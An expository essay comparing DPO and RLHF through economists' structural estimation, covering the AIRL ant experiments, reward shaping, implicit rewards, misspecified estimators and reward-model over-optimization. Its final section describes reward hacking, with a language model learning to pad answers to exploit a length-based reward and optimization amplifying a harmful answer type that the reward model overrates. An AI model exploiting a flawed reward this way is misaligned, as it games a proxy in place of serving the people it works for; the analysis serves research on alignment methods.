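In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) ran the best-known experiment on whether a reward transfers better than behaviour. They trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run forwards, then gave several algorithms its demonstrations but not the true reward.

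GAIL, an imitation algorithm, trains a second network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and trains the learner to behave so that the network can't tell them apart. Once the learner succeeds, the network gives every action the same score, so it is useless as a reward for later training. AIRL works in a similar way but also recovers a reward.

Fu and colleagues then disabled and shrank the ant's two front legs. The healthy ant runs sideways. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which repeated the test, notes that the disabled ant cannot, so it needs a new gait. Fu and colleagues transferred the imitator's decision rule to the disabled ant unchanged, and trained a new decision rule on each recovered reward. The table shows average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

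| Method | Healthy ant | Two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 1,537.9 | 315.5 |
| Imitation (GAIL) | 1,358.7 | −58.8 |
| Recovered reward (AIRL, state-only) | 1,089.3 | 130.3 |
| Older reward-recovery method (GAN-GCL) | 460.6 | −43.4 at best |

Imitation performed best on the healthy ant but failed completely on the disabled one. Trained on AIRL's reward, the disabled ant learned to turn and face forwards, then crawl on its hind legs, but it scored only 41% as much as one trained on the true reward.

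A reward to retrain on was not enough by itself. GAN-GCL also supplied one, and the ant retrained on it never started moving, although the method did poorly on the healthy ant too. Later results with AIRL are mixed. *f-IRL* (2020) used Fu and colleagues' code for the disabled ant but could not match their reported performance. In *oIRL* (2020), AIRL scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg but −11.6 on an ant with all its legs doubled in length.

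### How the method separates the reward from the environment

Fu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a tiny world. From a starting point, an agent can take action *a* to reach place A or action *b* to reach place B, and then it returns to the start. Leaving A earns a point and leaving B loses one. An observer who sees the agent choose *a* every time could infer either that A is valuable or that action *a* is, since both rewards fully explain the behaviour. If the two actions then swap destinations, an agent trained on the first reward switches to *b*, while an agent trained on the second keeps choosing *a* and loses a point every round.

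In general, behaviour in one environment cannot distinguish a reward $r$ from any reward of the form

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state, $\gamma$ the discount on future rewards, and $\Phi$ any function of the state. The extra terms, known as shaping, don't change which behaviour is best in the original environment. They can change it in a new one, where the same action leads to a different $s'$.

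AIRL makes room for the shaping in order to throw it away. It fits a score

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

that helps to tell the expert's steps from the learner's. At the optimum, $f$ equals the advantage of the expert's action: how far the future reward it leads to exceeds the value of the current state. Because $g$ depends only on the current state, $h$ has to absorb the effects of where an action leads. The researchers discard $h$ and train the new agent on $g$.

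Fu and colleagues proved that the learned reward $g$ equals the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, each action has one certain result, every state is linked to every other through chains of states that share a possible predecessor, and training reaches the optimum. They also proved that only a state-only reward can be safe under every possible change of environment. In random worlds with 16 states, the state-only version found the true reward and still led to the best behaviour after the environment changed. A version whose reward could also depend on actions did little better than random.

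People often care about actions, such as paying for something, so Rawat and Rust think economic applications rarely meet these conditions. Economists usually fix the value of one action in each state instead. In a study of serial fiction readers, for example, researchers assumed that giving up on a story is worth zero. As in the consumption example, a wrong assumption may go unnoticed until the environment changes.

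Rawat and Rust also describe a trivial reward that fits any behaviour, the logarithm of each action's probability. This reward includes the shaping, so it can mislead in a new environment. DPO's implicit reward has the same form. With a beta of 1 and a reference model that gives every option equal probability, it equals the trivial reward plus a constant. This suggests that a DPO-trained model's implicit reward is specific to its training environment, which is the strongest form of the argument for a separate reward.

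### What counts as a new regime for a language model

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) interprets the formula for the best trained model as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward divided by beta as the evidence. Changing the reference model or beta therefore changes the best model, even if people's preferences stay the same. New prompts, new tools and longer tasks can also change it.

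| Change | What the old reward could supply | What developers must retrain |
|---|---|---|
| New reference model | The new best probabilities, from the same scores | The language model |
| Another beta | The new best probabilities, from the same scores | The language model |
| New prompts | Scores for answers that nobody has labelled | The language model, and the reward model if the prompts are too unfamiliar |
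| New tools | Scores for finished work, if the reward judges results | The language model, and the reward model if it had learned to score the use of the old tools |
| Multi-step tasks | Scores for the final result, if the same standards apply | The language model, and usually the reward model, on comparisons of whole tasks |

The three answers in the earlier example had rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If a new reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the best probabilities at a beta of 1 become 0.04, 0.17 and 0.78, and nobody has to compare the answers again. With real answers, developers would have to run reinforcement learning against the old reward model to approximate this result.

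The first two rows don't favour a separate reward model much. A developer who uses DPO can also rerun it on the old comparisons with a new reference model or beta, without new labels. The implicit reward would give the same three probabilities, since it differs from the original reward only by a constant. A separate reward model is more useful for new prompts, because it can score answers that are not in any set of comparisons. It could be most useful for new tools and multi-step tasks, where the results of the language model's actions change, but those are also the cases where the old reward model is most likely to need retraining.

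### Does a chatbot have an environment?

The best objection to this argument is that answering a single prompt involves no environment that could change. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DPO's original derivation treats a whole answer as one action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) instead treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. This adds little to the environment, because choosing a token only adds it to the end of the text, and nothing corresponds to disabling an ant's legs.

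The shaping is also harmless in this setting. Rafailov and colleagues showed that at the optimum, the implicit reward of a single token is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the value of continuing from text $s$ (the expected future reward, less the penalty for departing from the reference model). Each token's score therefore mixes reward with expectations about the future, just as in the ant's case. But over a complete answer the intermediate values cancel. What remains is the answer's total reward minus the value of the prompt, which is the same for every answer to that prompt. For a model that only answers single prompts, the objection succeeds in theory, and the ant is poor evidence for keeping a separate reward.

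It is much weaker for a model that uses tools over many steps. Leike and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning can describe essentially any economically valuable computer task as a sequence of keystrokes and mouse movements. After each action, the agent sees whatever the search engine, database or website returns. Those responses can change even when what the user wants stays the same.

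Suppose an agent has to find a company's revenue. It can query a database or search the web, and it reports whatever figure it finds. A correct figure earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Beta is 1, and the reference model picks each tool half the time. While the database is right and the web is wrong, the best agent queries the database 73% of the time. The implicit reward is 0.38 for choosing the database and −0.62 for choosing the web. Then the database goes out of date and the web becomes right. A reward that depends on the figure now favours the web, and retraining on it produces an agent that searches the web 73% of the time. The old implicit reward still favours the database by 1 point. A separate reward model helps only if it can recognize the correct figure, and a model trained on last year's accounts might not.

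Tools with unpredictable results cause another problem for DPO, because the intermediate values cancel only if each action has one certain result. A person may prefer one record of an agent's work because the agent's search happened to return a good page. DPO can fit that preference only by making the actions in that record more likely, so the actions get credit for luck. Rawat attributes DPO's failure in a simulated grid, where the agent slipped on 10% of its moves, to this effect. The resulting agent scored −118% of the best possible value.

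DPO did better in Rawat's job-search simulation, where chance mattered less. A worker accepts or rejects offers that differ in wages and amenities, and may later quit. The algorithms learned only from comparisons showing which of two 15-period careers the worker would prefer. With 5,000 comparisons, a neural reward model reached 99.9% of the best possible value, while DPO levelled off at about 95%. In one run, DPO's decisions matched the best ones in 57% of situations, compared with 96% for the reward model. But a reward model that wrongly treated all jobs as having the same amenities stayed at 91% of the best possible value, below DPO, however many comparisons it had.

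Rawat computed decisions from the learned rewards using the true odds of offers and layoffs, which DPO did not have. He notes that the advantage depends on knowing or being able to estimate such odds. The labour market also stayed the same after training, so the simulation shows the benefit of planning with an explicit reward but does not test whether that reward would still work in a changed environment.

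An explicit reward can fail such a test too. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car whose reward mixes drivers' preferences with the behaviour of city traffic may drive badly in the countryside, much as a reduced-form model or an imitator would. AIRL's guarantee gives language agents little protection. A language agent's state is the text so far, which records every action the agent has taken, so even a state-only reward can favour querying the database. Each text can also be reached only from the same text without its last token, so the links between states that the guarantee requires are missing.

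Developers could show the reward model only the finished work. It then couldn't reward the use of a particular tool, but it also couldn't penalize a harmful step along the way. They could also collect comparisons under several sets of tools. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its reward up to a constant.

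## The case that the trained model still contains the reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* describes the trained network as representing both the language model and the reward, and its subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model". On this view, DPO estimates what annotators want, just as RLHF does, and anyone who keeps the reference model can compute the estimate after training. This contradicts the argument for a separate reward model, which assumes that a developer who uses DPO ends up with only a decision rule.

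### Why the implicit form can match any reward

Two rewards are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. According to the theorem in *Direct Preference Optimization*, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as long as the reference model gives every answer nonzero probability.

The proof is short. Take any reward $r$ and subtract a term that depends only on the prompt:

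$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}$$

The result is equivalent to $r$ and, by the formula for the best model, equals $\beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_r$ is the best model for $r$. Only one member of each class has this form, because the probabilities in $\pi_r$ must add up to one, which fixes the level of the reward.

The level of the implicit reward is arbitrary for each prompt, so scores can't be reliably compared across prompts. Rawat works through an example in which the prompts are an engine with low mileage and one with high mileage, and the answers are to keep the engine or replace it. Keeping it has a true reward of 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, but the implicit rewards are 0.24 and 0.30, in the opposite order. Within each mileage, the gap between keeping and replacing is still correct. A developer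 can therefore use an implicit reward to choose between answers to one prompt, but not to find the prompts that the model handles worst. Preference comparisons don't determine the level of an explicit reward either, so this is not an argument for RLHF.

The theorem covers what the implicit form can express, but training might still fail to find the right reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* tested this in an experiment where the true reward was available. GPT-2-large, a small model, continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the comparisons and the final scores. DPO got more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. So DPO can optimize the shared objective very well on a simple task, but the experiment did not test whether the reward inside the trained model would work anywhere else.

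### Is DPO a reduced-form method?

Economists have good reason to doubt that DPO is reduced-form. Economists who study consumer choice typically assume that people value each option at some reward plus random noise, derive the probability of each choice, and pick the parameters that make the observed choices most likely. DPO does the same with annotators. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of their choices under a random-utility model, and its parameters describe a reward. Rawat traces DPO directly back to Daniel McFadden's logit model of the 1970s, through inverse reinforcement learning and John Rust's dynamic models. A reduced-form counterpart would fine-tune the language model on the preferred answers alone, which copies what annotators liked without estimating how much they liked it.

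Economists have also taken a similar shortcut. In a dynamic choice model, the obvious way to estimate a reward is to guess one, solve the whole decision problem for it, compare the solution with people's behaviour, and guess again. This can take a very long time. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller avoided most of the work by starting from the choice probabilities, which economists can estimate directly from the data. As Rawat and Rust explain, if the noise has the usual logit form and a scale of one, then

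$$\log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, including everything that follows from it. If people choose three options 9.0%, 24.5% and 66.5% of the time, the second is worth one point more than the first, and the third one point more than the second. With these differences in hand, the economist can estimate the reward without solving the decision problem over and over. The estimates are less precise, because errors in the choice probabilities carry over, but the method is as structural as the slower one.

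DPO inverts probabilities in the same way:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)} = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$$

When beta is 1 and the reference model gives every answer the same probability, this is Hotz and Miller's formula for a single decision. In both cases the researcher can estimate preferences without a computationally heavy optimization.

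Hotz and Miller invert the probabilities of choices that people actually made, whereas DPO inverts the probabilities of a language model. The annotators only chose between two answers at a time. To connect their choices to the model's probabilities, DPO relies on the formula for the best RLHF model while it fits the data. If the language model can't take the form that the formula requires, the reward DPO infers for the annotators may be wrong.

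DPO is therefore structural in the modern sense Heckman described, since it has an explicit model of preferences with parameters to estimate. Whether it is structural in the Cowles sense depends on which changes leave its reward intact.

### Moving the reward to a new reference model

A new reference model is a change that it should survive. Suppose a developer used DPO in the earlier example with three answers, whose rewards were 0, 1 and 2, and now wants to start from a new reference model with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. At the same beta, the new best model is proportional to

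$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\text{new}}(y|x) \cdot \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Old trained model | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Ratio of trained to reference | 0.358 | 0.973 | 2.645 |
| New reference probability | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| New reference times ratio | 0.072 | 0.195 | 1.587 |
| New best model | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.86 |

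The original rewards give the same last row, but the developer needed neither them nor the old comparisons.

The trained model alone is not enough to recover the reward. It gives C a probability of 0.53, which reflects both how much the annotators liked C and how unlikely C was under the old reference model. Separating the two requires the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. Developers who keep the reference model therefore have the reward as well as a decision rule, and the critics' claim that only a decision rule remains applies to those who delete it.

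### When the language model cannot express the reward

The example works because the trained model can give the three answers any probabilities, and the theorem makes the same assumption. Real language models have billions of parameters, but the number of possible answers is far larger, so a change that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does in this case. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit rewards that the language model can express. They prove that DPO picks the member of $\mathcal{R}$ that minimizes

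$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{\text{pair}} \; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{true}} \,\|\, p_r\big)$$

where $n_{\text{pair}}$ is the number of times annotators compared the pair, $p_{\text{true}}$ is the true probability that they prefer one answer to the other, $p_r$ is the probability that reward $r$ predicts, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the discrepancy between the two. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, the sum can reach zero and the counts don't matter. If it doesn't, DPO has to accept errors somewhere, and it accepts the largest ones on the pairs that annotators seldom compared.

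Their example has three answers, here called J, K and L, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third. The language model has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives J, K and L probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising $\theta$ makes J more likely and K less likely. K has the highest reward, so $\theta$ ought to be negative.

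Suppose beta is 1 and annotators compare J with K five times, K with L five times, and J with L fifty times. Most of the comparisons are now between J and L. Annotators prefer J in 73% of these, and the model can fit this only by raising $\theta$, which pushes K down. DPO settles at a $\theta$ of about 0.40. Its implicit reward then predicts that annotators prefer K to J only 31% of the time, when the true figure is 73%. The trained model's average reward is lower than the untrained model's.

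| | Reference model | DPO, counts 5, 5 and 50 | DPO, equal counts | RLHF on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of J (reward 1) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Probability of K (reward 2) | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Probability of L (reward 0) | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Average reward | 1.00 | 0.896 | 1.17 | 1.42 |

More data in the same proportions would not change the result, even with five million, five million and fifty million comparisons. Equal counts do help, since $\theta$ becomes negative and the average reward rises to 1.17. But the implicit reward is still wrong, because it now ranks L above J. The economist in the earlier consumption example made a similar mistake by assuming that every household plans ahead. Her model fitted the income changes she had seen but failed on others.

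Gopalan and colleagues prove the reversal for a large beta and sufficiently lopsided counts, and the table shows that it also happens at a beta of 1. They contrast DPO with RLHF, which can't lower the average reward in this way if the reward model is accurate. But suppose the reward model were as limited as the language model and could only give J, K and L scores of $t$, $-t$ and 0. It would minimize the same sum, reach the same $t$ of 0.40, and lead RLHF to the same bad model. The example therefore favours RLHF only if a reward model can express people's preferences better than the language model can. This fits the finding by Swamy and colleagues that the two routes coincide when both can express the same rewards.

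### A repair that leaves part of the reward behind

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair, AuxDPO, that gives every answer in the training data its own adjustable offset. The loss uses the implicit reward plus the offset, so the sum can match preferences that the implicit reward can't match alone. Without a restriction, the offsets could fit all the data and the model would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore penalizes offsets that would change which way RLHF moves the language model, at least for small moves away from the reference model.

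In the example, the restriction requires J and K to have the same offset. If both have an offset of 1.5, L has none, and $\theta$ is −0.5, the scores are 1, 2 and 0. These equal the true rewards, so the comparison counts no longer matter. The trained model gives K a probability of 0.51 and has an average reward of 1.20. RLHF does better at a beta of 1, with an average reward of 1.42, because the restriction is accurate only when beta is large and the model stays near its starting point.

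AuxDPO improves the model's behavior but doesn't put the whole reward in the model. Part of the reward is in the offsets, which belong to the training examples, not the language model. Rewards calculated from the trained and reference models alone would be −0.5 for J, 0.5 for K and 0 for L, so L would again rank above J. RLHF has the same problem here if the developer throws away the reward model, since RLHF's $\theta$ of about −1 also puts L above J. A limited language model can perform as well on a reward as its parameters allow and still not contain that reward. In that case, a separate reward model holds information that the trained model lacks.

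In experiments with real language models, AuxDPO clearly improved on DPO. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a collection of chat comparisons, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO version 27.1% and the AuxDPO version 39.3%. AuxDPO raised the scores in biology, history and law, which DPO had lowered. When they trained on comparisons built from MMLU-Pro itself, the DPO version scored 46.6% and the AuxDPO version 52.0%. AuxDPO also did much better than DPO on smaller models when training could change only the last layer or a small add-on to it, where limited expressiveness should hurt most.

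These results fit the theory but don't show that it explains the gain. An offset for every answer might also compensate for careless labels, which would help even if the language model could express the true reward. The experiments compared AuxDPO with DPO and two of its variants, IPO and DPOP, but not with RLHF, so they can't show how much of the gap to RLHF AuxDPO closes.

### How the choice of answers enters the reward

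The counts in Gopalan and colleagues' example matter only because the language model is limited. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, describe another way for the data collection to affect the reward. They drop the Bradley-Terry assumption and suppose that the chosen answers come from one distribution, $\pi_w$, and the rejected answers independently from another, $\pi_l$. DPO's implicit reward is then, up to a constant,

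$$\log \frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}$$

This reward can be a poor guide to what people want. To save on annotation, a developer might take the chosen answers from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model. The reward then measures how typical an answer is of the strong model. If 6% of the strong model's answers are in a particular style, but only 2% of the weak model's are, that style gains a reward of $\log 3$, or 1.1 points, whether or not anyone likes it.

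Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF may converge to very different models. The theorem alone doesn't support this. Under their independence assumption, take a pair that consists of $y$ and $y'$. The probability that $y$ is the chosen one is

$$\frac{\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y')}{\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y') + \pi_w(y')\,\pi_l(y)}$$

which is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula with the log ratio as the reward. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs, with the same loss and enough capacity, would learn the same thing. The developer's shortcut would therefore mislead both methods equally.

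Both methods also depend on which answers annotators compare. Rawat points out that the data identify reward differences only on the comparisons they cover. If annotators compare formal answers only with formal ones and casual answers only with casual ones, no amount of such data can determine how much they prefer one style to the other. Either kind of reward will still give a number for that gap, but the number will come from how the network generalizes.

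### When the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer

A different challenge concerns the reference model. Yang and colleagues start from the formula for the best RLHF model, which implies that

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The preferred answer $y_w$ has the higher reward, so training makes it more likely relative to the rejected answer $y_l$. But if the reference model makes $y_l$ much more likely than $y_w$, $y_l$ can still be the more likely answer under the best RLHF model. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer 20 times as likely as the preferred one, and the preferred answer's reward is two points higher. At a beta of 1, the best model still makes the rejected answer 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one, but at a beta of 0.5 it makes the preferred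 answer 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one.

The DPO loss on a pair can fall from 0.69 to 0.13 while the model remains more likely to write the answer that annotators rejected than the one they preferred, so a developer who watches only the loss would not notice this.

Yang and colleagues go further and argue that the derivation of DPO assumes, without saying so, that the best RLHF model gives every preferred answer the higher probability. Where this assumption fails, they say, DPO and RLHF pursue fundamentally different objectives, so the two are equivalent only if the reference model is good enough. This interpretation is hard to accept because the derivation never uses that assumption. It rearranges an equation that holds for any reward and any reference model that gives every answer some probability. With a sufficiently flexible model and enough Bradley-Terry data, DPO in the example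 would also end up with the rejected answer 2.7 times as likely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF produces such a model too, and call it the optimal trade-off between reward and the penalty. The problem they found is mostly a limitation of the objective that both methods share.

They also warn that DPO can get trapped because its gradient weakens before the preferred answer overtakes the other. In DPO, the weight on a pair is

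$$\sigma\!\left(-\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

At the start of training it equals one half, however bad the reference model is. In the example it would fall to 0.12 by the time the model reaches the RLHF optimum, and to about 0.05 when the two answers become equally likely. So the weakening is real, but part of it occurs because the model has reached the objective's optimum.

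The condition can also fail for a harmless reason. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so a long answer usually has a much lower probability than a short one. If a model gives each token a probability of one half, adding ten tokens makes an answer about a thousand times less likely. When annotators prefer a careful paragraph to a one-line reply, the reference model will almost always give the one-line reply a higher probability. The model may still be well aligned, and it may still write careful paragraphs often, because the probability of writing one is spread over many possible paragraphs.

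Yang and colleagues' method, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds constraints that push the trained model to give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. The constraints may be useful, but they change the RLHF objective rather than restore DPO's equivalence to it.

The case also shows why the reward is in the ratio and not in the trained model's probabilities. The rejected answer has the higher probability, but the implicit reward correctly ranks the preferred answer ahead by two points.

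### Rewards for tokens

So far each answer has counted as one action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al., 2024) instead applies DPO to the choice of each token. Before a language model picks a token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every candidate and converts these scores into probabilities. The paper shows that each logit can be read as a value $Q$, the total future reward that the token leads to. It also proves that, under mild assumptions, each possible set of token rewards corresponds to exactly one set of these values. DPO adjusts the logits until the implied rewards fit the annotators' comparisons.

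The implicit reward in a DPO-trained model is more detailed than the output of an ordinary explicit reward model, which usually scores only the finished answer. Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO can assign some of the credit for a good answer to particular tokens. They also found that DPO-trained models gave better answers with a simple beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most likely ones. They interpret the beam search as a search over the implicit reward.

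However, their result also implies that every language model is optimal for some reward, even a model that was never trained on comparisons. They note that this reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. It is therefore always true that a language model contains a reward, and this is interesting only if the reward matches that of the annotators.

The trivial reward that Rawat and Rust describe, the logarithm of someone's choice probabilities, shows the same thing about people. The value of being in situation $s$, if no later situation has any value, is

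$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{\log \pi(a|s)} = \log 1 = 0$$

Every situation therefore has a value of zero, so no action is better because of the situation it leads to, and the best choice probabilities are the ones the economist started with. The recipe fits any behavior equally well, whether it comes from a chess master, a beginner or a coin toss.

With 100 situations and three actions in each, a reward consists of 300 numbers. The choice probabilities supply only 200 independent numbers, because the three in each situation add up to one, so they can't determine the reward by themselves. The economist has to add one more number per situation, usually by fixing the reward of one action. Using the logarithm of the choice probabilities as the reward instead sets the value of every situation to zero. DPO's implicit reward does the same when its normalization is applied step by step. This convention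 is harmless for a single prompt, but for an agent with tools it is a substantive assumption and usually a false one, because an agent that has found the right document is better off than one that hasn't.

### Which changes the implicit reward survives

The consequences depend on what changes. Leaving out discounting, Rawat and Rust write a reward with shaping as

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} h(s')\,p(s'|s,a) - h(s)$$

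where $p(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to situation $s'$, and $h$ can be any function. For an implicit reward at the optimum, $h$ is the value of each situation in the training environment. If the environment changes, $\hat r$ still carries the old $p$, and it overrates an action by however much the change has lowered the average $h$ of the situations it leads to.

The agent from the previous section, which looks up a company's revenue in a database or on the web, shows the difference. Its implicit reward is one point higher for the database than for the web, because the database was right and the web was wrong during training. The table shows how often the agent should query the database after various changes, and how often it would if a developer retrained it on the old implicit reward for choosing a tool.

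| Change | Best share of database queries | Share under the old implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| The reference model picks the database 20% of the time instead of 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Beta falls from 1 to 0.5 | 88% | 88% |
| Each database query costs a known 0.5 points | 62% | 62% |
| The database is right only half the time | 62% | 73% |
| The database is wrong and the web is right | 27% | 73% |

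The first three changes don't alter where the actions lead, and the implicit reward handles them perfectly. For the fee, the developer subtracts 0.5 from the score for choosing the database. The last two changes do alter where the actions lead, and the implicit reward gives the wrong answer for both.

In 2021 the economists Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues asked which predictions a dynamic choice model can support when the data do not determine the reward. Rawat and Rust quote their conclusion, a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism". Some predictions about behaviour and welfare depend heavily on the assumption used to determine the reward, while important classes of predictions are the same under any such assumption. This is close to Marschak's maxim, since a developer who only plans to change the reference model or beta can use any reward in the equivalent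 class, not just the true one.

A developer who plans to replace a tool needs the true reward, or at least one that isn't tied to the old tool. The developer can't tell from the old comparisons whether the implicit reward is safe to use, because the true reward and the misleading one fit them equally well.

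## The case that a learned reward model is itself unstable

The first two positions differ on whether DPO keeps the reward, but both rest on the assumption that the reward is worth keeping. The third position is that it may not be. An explicit reward model is a statistical summary of people's judgements about answers that language models wrote in one period. If that summary fails for a later model's answers, the reward model is no more structural than the coefficients in the Lucas critique.

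### When length stops going with quality

For example, suppose a language model uses 100 words to make each useful point and never pads its answers. Annotators value each useful point at 1 and would subtract 0.5 for every 100 words of padding, but they have never seen any padding. A reward model that adds 1 to the score for every 100 words therefore fits their choices perfectly.

| Answer | Useful points | Words | Annotators' reward | Reward model's score |
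|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, short | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Old model, long | 3 | 300 | 3 | 3 |
| New model, padded | 3 | 600 | 1.5 | 6 |
| New model, heavily padded | 3 | 900 | 0 | 9 |

Developers then train a new language model on this reward. Padding is easier than finding another useful point, so the new model learns to pad its answers. Annotators would choose the plain 300-word answer over the 600-word one 82% of the time, while the reward model predicts 5%. If the developers refitted the word-counting reward to answers that all had three useful points and differed only in padding, an extra 100 words would lower the reward by half a point instead of raising it by a full point.

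This problem fits Goodhart's law better than the Lucas critique. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, an idea that goes back partly to a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. The problem is still the closest analogue of the Lucas critique, because a relation that held in past data breaks once developers use it to steer behaviour, and the language model is the agent that adjusts. But Lucas's coefficients summarized the decisions of the same households and firms that adjusted, while the reward model summarizes the decisions of annotators, who need not change. The language model also doesn't need expectations about the future, since training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

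The annotators' preferences stay the same, so a correct reward would still be correct after the change. Suppose a reward adds $p$ for each useful point in an answer and $q$ for every 100 words. Every reward with $p+q=1$ fits the old comparisons perfectly, including the word counter ($p=0$, $q=1$) and the annotators' true reward ($p=1.5$, $q=-0.5$). A few comparisons between padded and plain answers could distinguish these rewards.

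### How far a reward model can be trusted

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic demonstration of over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Human labels at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimized answers against a proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

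They optimized in two ways: with PPO, and with best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. Under the first formula, the whole gain is gone at twice the distance of the peak; under the second, at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with $n$ up to 60,000.

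Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, because random noise in the proxy cannot explain it. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise, but the gold score still rises. When the gold score and the noise have equal variance, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score, just as Lucas's producers respond to half of a price change. Gao and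 colleagues also use length as their example. In other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, they had seen models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

A reward model can be accurate on average and still cause this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that optimization can concentrate on the answers whose scores are too high. In another invented case, suppose the reference model writes a harmful kind of answer 1% of the time. Its true reward is −2, but the reward model gives it 6, and every other answer correctly gets 0. The average error across the reference model's answers is only 0.08 points, but the best model for this reward writes the harmful kind 80% of the time at a beta of 1 and 17% of the time at a beta of 2. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the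 economist Joshua Gans similarly concludes that RLHF improves quality when the learned reward is right and can amplify its errors when it is not.

Adding comparisons improves a learned reward model, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) fitted proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It then found the value of $n$, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n sampling with the proxy gave the highest score from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The peak gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that pattern continued, another improvement as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost as well and would lower that number to 150 million.

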